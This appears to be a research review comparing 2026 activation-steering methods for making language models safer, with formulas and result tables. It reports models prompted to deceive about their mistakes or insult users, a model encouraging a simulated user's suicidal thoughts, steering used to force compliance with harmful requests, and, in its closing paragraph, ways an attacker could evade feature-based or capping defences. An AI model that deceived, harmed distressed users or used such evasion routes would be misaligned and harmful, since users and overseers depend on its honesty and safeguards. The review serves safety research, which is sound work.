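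Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared fixed steering with two methods of this kind. They trained a linear classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, which gave them a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m. With ρ for a token's projection onto v̂, the edits are:

- Fixed steering: h′ = h + αv, where v is v̂ scaled to the gap between the honest and dishonest averages
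- Target steering: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and otherwise no change
- Mirror steering: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and otherwise no change

The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for honest answers. Mirror steering with α = 1 reflects the token across the boundary. This table uses the values from the example and adds an input that starts just below the boundary.

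| Edit | Starts at −2 | Starts at 0.5 | Starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, adding 6 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Target of 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mirror, α = 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |

Target steering has a jump at the boundary. A token at 0.99 moves by about 3, but a token at 1 doesn't move. Mirror steering avoids the jump because its push shrinks as a token nears the boundary.

### Results for honesty and compassion

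Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could counteract a malicious system prompt. In the honesty tests, the prompt described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw, and told the model to deflect questions about the mistake. In the compassion tests, the prompt told the model to be dismissive towards people in distress. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B, with each method at its best setting.

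| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU change | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed steering | 75 | 89 | about −13 | 78 | 87 | about −7 |
| Target steering | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

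Target steering towards honesty lowered accuracy slightly more than fixed steering did. The activations for ordinary exam questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method steered text that had nothing to do with honesty. This is the same problem as a detector's false alarms. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the drop in MMLU accuracy from target steering was only about 0.6 points.

Mirror steering did the least damage, but it also restored less honesty. In Qwen, honesty rose from 31 to 54 with mirror steering, 66 with target steering and 80 with fixed steering. Mirror steering may therefore do less damage partly because it has a weaker effect. The evidence for mirror and target steering is stronger on compassion, which they raised from 20 to 78 and 77 in Qwen, compared with 71 for fixed steering.

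The best value of α for target steering towards honesty was 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. That is extreme, even though the standard deviation describes averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. The benefit of target steering therefore probably comes more from leaving many tokens unsteered than from keeping the steered ones in their usual range.

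Steering Llama towards compassion at a fixed strength of 4 or more also lengthened its answers from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. The limit was 1,024, so many answers probably reached it. With target and mirror steering, answers were no longer than those the model gave to a good prompt. However, the best fixed strength was only 2, and fixed steering did not lengthen Qwen's answers.

Even at the chosen settings, Llama's answers became more repetitive with some steering methods over a ten-turn conversation with a simulated user in distress. With fixed steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within each answer rose from about 4% to 18%. The share rose less with target steering and stayed stable with mirror steering.

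The largest difference appeared when the malicious prompt told Llama to insult people. Fixed steering needed a strength of 3 to restore civility. When the model followed ordinary instructions at that strength, a judge preferred its answers only 6% of the time. For the other two methods, that rate stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. The team measured civility and general quality at different layers, so the two results don't describe exactly the same edit.

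All three methods worked much better when they also steered the prompt tokens. With target steering, Llama's honesty score was 77 when both the prompt and the answer were steered, but 42 when only the answer was. Steering the prompt probably weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. Herbster and colleagues left refusal for future work and did not test whether their methods cause over-refusal.

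### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar one-sided edit to keep models in their default assistant persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the default assistant. How far a model's activations lie along this direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model is to its default persona.

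Some jailbreaks work by giving the model another persona, but a model can also drift away from its assistant persona without an attack. In simulated conversations, this happened when users were in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. Llama eventually encouraged one simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping activations reduced this behaviour.

With v as the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, activation capping is

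h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

The edit raises the projection to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the "cap" is a floor. In the earlier example, a floor of 1 would move the inputs at −2 and 0.5 up to 1 and leave the input at 3 unchanged. As with clamping, inputs below the floor end up with the same projection, but none overshoots the floor.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections from a sample of 912,000 answers, many of them written in character. Capping one layer had little effect, so they capped activations at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

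Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in relative terms. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5% of the time on the three unsteered models, so a cut of that size would leave a rate of roughly 26 to 35%. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to the same kinds of question 0.5 to 4.5% of the time.

Capping did not reduce overall performance on four tests: instruction following, emotional intelligence, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. However, the team chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests and jailbreaks, so the final figures are probably slightly too favorable.

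None of the benchmarks measured over-refusal. In a separate experiment, the team added the Assistant Axis to activations instead of capping them. The models usually gave harmless answers to harmful questions, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. This result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test capping on harmless requests.

A floor also depends on the inputs used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen 3 32B. If ordinary answers in another language have projections below the English floor, the cap will constantly alter them. If their projections are far above the floor, the model could drift a long way before the cap takes effect.

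### Minimising collateral damage

An edit that must reach a given value along one direction can still vary in what it does to all the others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Their method, COAST, keeps the length of the activation the same and fixes its cosine similarity with the steering direction. Among the activations x that meet both conditions, it searches for the one that minimises

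collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Σ is the average of aaᵀ over activations a from a sample of reference text. A change therefore receives a larger penalty along directions where those activations are usually large.

Suppose that h = (0, 0.8, 0.6), the steering direction is (1, 0, 0) and the required cosine similarity is 0.6. The simplest solution, known as Slerp, rotates h straight towards the steering direction. This shrinks the other two numbers in proportion and gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). If Σ weights changes to the second number nine times as heavily as changes to the third, the best solution is instead about (0.6, 0.73, 0.33). It moves the activation slightly further overall, but halves the weighted sum of squared changes to the second and third numbers, from 0.24 to 0.12.

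AlphaSteer uses a similar statistic to keep its change to activations near zero on harmless requests. Sharp removal searches for the directions to which the model's output is most sensitive. COAST instead changes how the activation reaches the target, and it applies to every input.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests, so a higher attack success rate means the steering worked better. At the same success rate, COAST kept accuracy up to 20 points higher than simple addition did, but Slerp did nearly as well. These figures are averages over a range of steering strengths, and accuracy is averaged across six benchmarks.

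| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Most of the advantage over addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation without changing its length, which Slerp also does. Weighting by Σ adds little in these tests. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so differences this small could easily be noise.

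The team also found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on every benchmark in Qwen 2.5 14B. However, the data points came from two methods at different strengths, and stronger steering increases collateral damage and lowers accuracy. A simpler measure of how far steering moved the activations might have predicted accuracy just as well.

### Replacing the layer that receives the push

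Supervised transcoder replacement, or STR, changes part of the model before anyone steers it. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its input it imitates an MLP. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replaced the MLP in one layer with a transcoder and trained it while steering its features with a temporary vector. The training loss has three parts with equal weight:

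- With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour.
- With steering on, its responses to harmful requests should match those of the original model.
- With steering off, its output on all the training text should match the original's.

The researchers then discarded the temporary vector and built new corrigibility vectors on the finished transcoder with three existing methods: CAA, SSV (which optimises a vector for the target behaviour alone) and OPIUM (which also tries to preserve safety). The table gives attack success rates on 1,073 harmful requests from three test sets not used in training, first with the original MLP and then with the transcoder.

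| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.4% → 10.9% | 17.2% → 16.3% | 10.9% → 11.1% |
| CAA | 45.9% → 14.5% | 25.8% → 14.4% | 32.8% → 12.3% |
| SSV | 42.5% → 14.4% | 20.4% → 15.4% | 35.0% → 12.9% |
| OPIUM | 38.9% → 13.8% | 17.4% → 16.5% | 26.3% → 12.4% |

In the original Gemma 3 4B, CAA raised the average probability of the corrigible answer by only 3 percentage points, from 77.1% to 80.3%, while attack success rose by 34 points. With the transcoder, the probability was 79.5% and most of the increase in attack success disappeared. This reduction was much smaller in Llama, where the original vectors had increased attack success less, and for OPIUM it was within the margin of error.

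Some of the target behaviour comes from the transcoder itself. In Gemma 3 12B, replacing the MLP with the transcoder raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 73.2% to 78.2% before any steering. CAA then raised it to 84.1%, so nearly half of the total gain came from the replacement. Setting the steering strength to zero leaves the transcoder in place, so an operator would have to put the old MLP back to restore the original model.

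Yu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is worth checking because, with steering on, the training loss preserves responses to harmful requests but not to ordinary ones. They also did not report collapse or general accuracy, and their harmful requests were direct, without jailbreaks.

### Suppressing the harmful answer while adding refusal

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a refusal vector can fail because the model still has strong support for a harmful answer. Its method, also called REINS, weakens that support and adds refusal in three steps. The numbers are the settings for Qwen 3.5 4B Base.

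1. The unsteered model begins an answer that the user never sees. REINS uses up to 32 tokens of it.
2. REINS estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to that opening and selects the 12 features with the highest scores, from the middle and late layers.
3. The model answers again with those features set to zero throughout, and with two refusal features turned up for the first eight tokens.

REINS-Gate adds a detector that reads the prompt and applies the method only if the prompt looks harmful.

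The team also built GUISE, a dataset of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as writing a screenplay or testing a company's security. Each has a safe counterpart on a similar subject. They used 600 of the harmful requests for calibration and 300 for testing. CorrSteer-A, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, amplifies features whose activity correlates with refusals. MT-Bench rates written answers in short conversations from 1 to 10.

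| Qwen 3.5 4B Base | Harmful | Refused | Collapsed | Safe prompts refused | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 7.25 |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | Not reported | 46.3% | 3.65 |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 22.3% | 45.4% | 3.15 |
| REINS-Gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 49.9% | 7.22 |

Without the gate, REINS lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by less than 5 points but cut the MT-Bench score by more than half, so a multiple-choice exam again did not detect most of the damage to written answers. The gate prevented nearly all of that damage and most of the over-refusal.

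The detector flagged 99.3% of the 300 harmful test prompts, all but about two, yet about 80 still got a harmful answer. Nearly all of those failures therefore happened with steering on, so better detection would have prevented few of them. However, the team calibrated the gate on other GUISE prompts, so it could miss more requests of an unfamiliar kind.

Both halves of REINS seem necessary. Suppressing the harmful features alone often produced harmless answers without a refusal, and adding refusal alone left many harmful answers. On three other sets of harmful requests, REINS reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 7%, and at most 5.6% of outputs collapsed. On one of these sets, AdvBench, CorrSteer-A had a harmful rate of 0% because every output collapsed.

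The main results come from a base model without safety training, and the team had revised the GUISE prompts until that model tended to answer them. The improvement was smaller in Gemma 3 1B, the only instruction-tuned model they steered, where harmful answers fell from 82.0% to 51.7% and collapse rose from 0.3% to 8.0%.

### Comparing the methods

These papers measured different things on different models, so their results can't support a ranking. The next table shows what each one reported.

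| Method and model | Safety gain | Over-refusal | Collapse | Accuracy | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and mirror steering, Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty 24 → 77 and 62 | Not measured | Less repetition than fixed steering | MMLU down by 0 to 16 points | Malicious system prompts only |
| Activation capping, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | Harmful answers down by nearly 60% | Not reported | Not reported | No overall loss on four benchmarks | Persona jailbreaks only |
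| COAST, four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters | None, because the goal was harmful compliance | Not reported | Perplexity only, close to Slerp's | Up to 20 points above simple addition | Not reported |
| STR with SSV, Gemma 3 4B | Attack success 42.5% → 14.4% | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Direct requests only |
| REINS-Gate, Qwen 3.5 4B Base | Harmful answers 90.3% → 26.7% | 3.7% → 4.7% | 0.3% → 2.3% | MMLU-Pro 50.0% → 49.9% | Disguised requests only |

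The safety gains are relative to different baselines. STR lowers the attack success rate compared with ordinary steering of the same model, but the rate is still 3 points higher than without steering. STR therefore makes it safer to steer for another purpose, but it doesn't make the original model safer. Capping and REINS-Gate make the model safer than it is without steering.

REINS-Gate has the most complete set of measurements, but they come mainly from one small base model. Capping was tested on much larger models with safety training, but its evaluation would benefit most from adding a test such as XSTest or FalseReject. STR lacks even a basic check of written answers to harmless questions.

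None of the five papers reports an attack optimised against the steered model. Such an attack might exploit how REINS selects features. If a prompt made the model start with a long, harmless introduction, the first 32 tokens might not reveal which features support the harmful part. To get around capping, an attacker would need a prompt that produces a harmful answer while the model's activations stay above the floor. Lu and colleagues found that activations near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, but they did not design their prompts to get around a cap.
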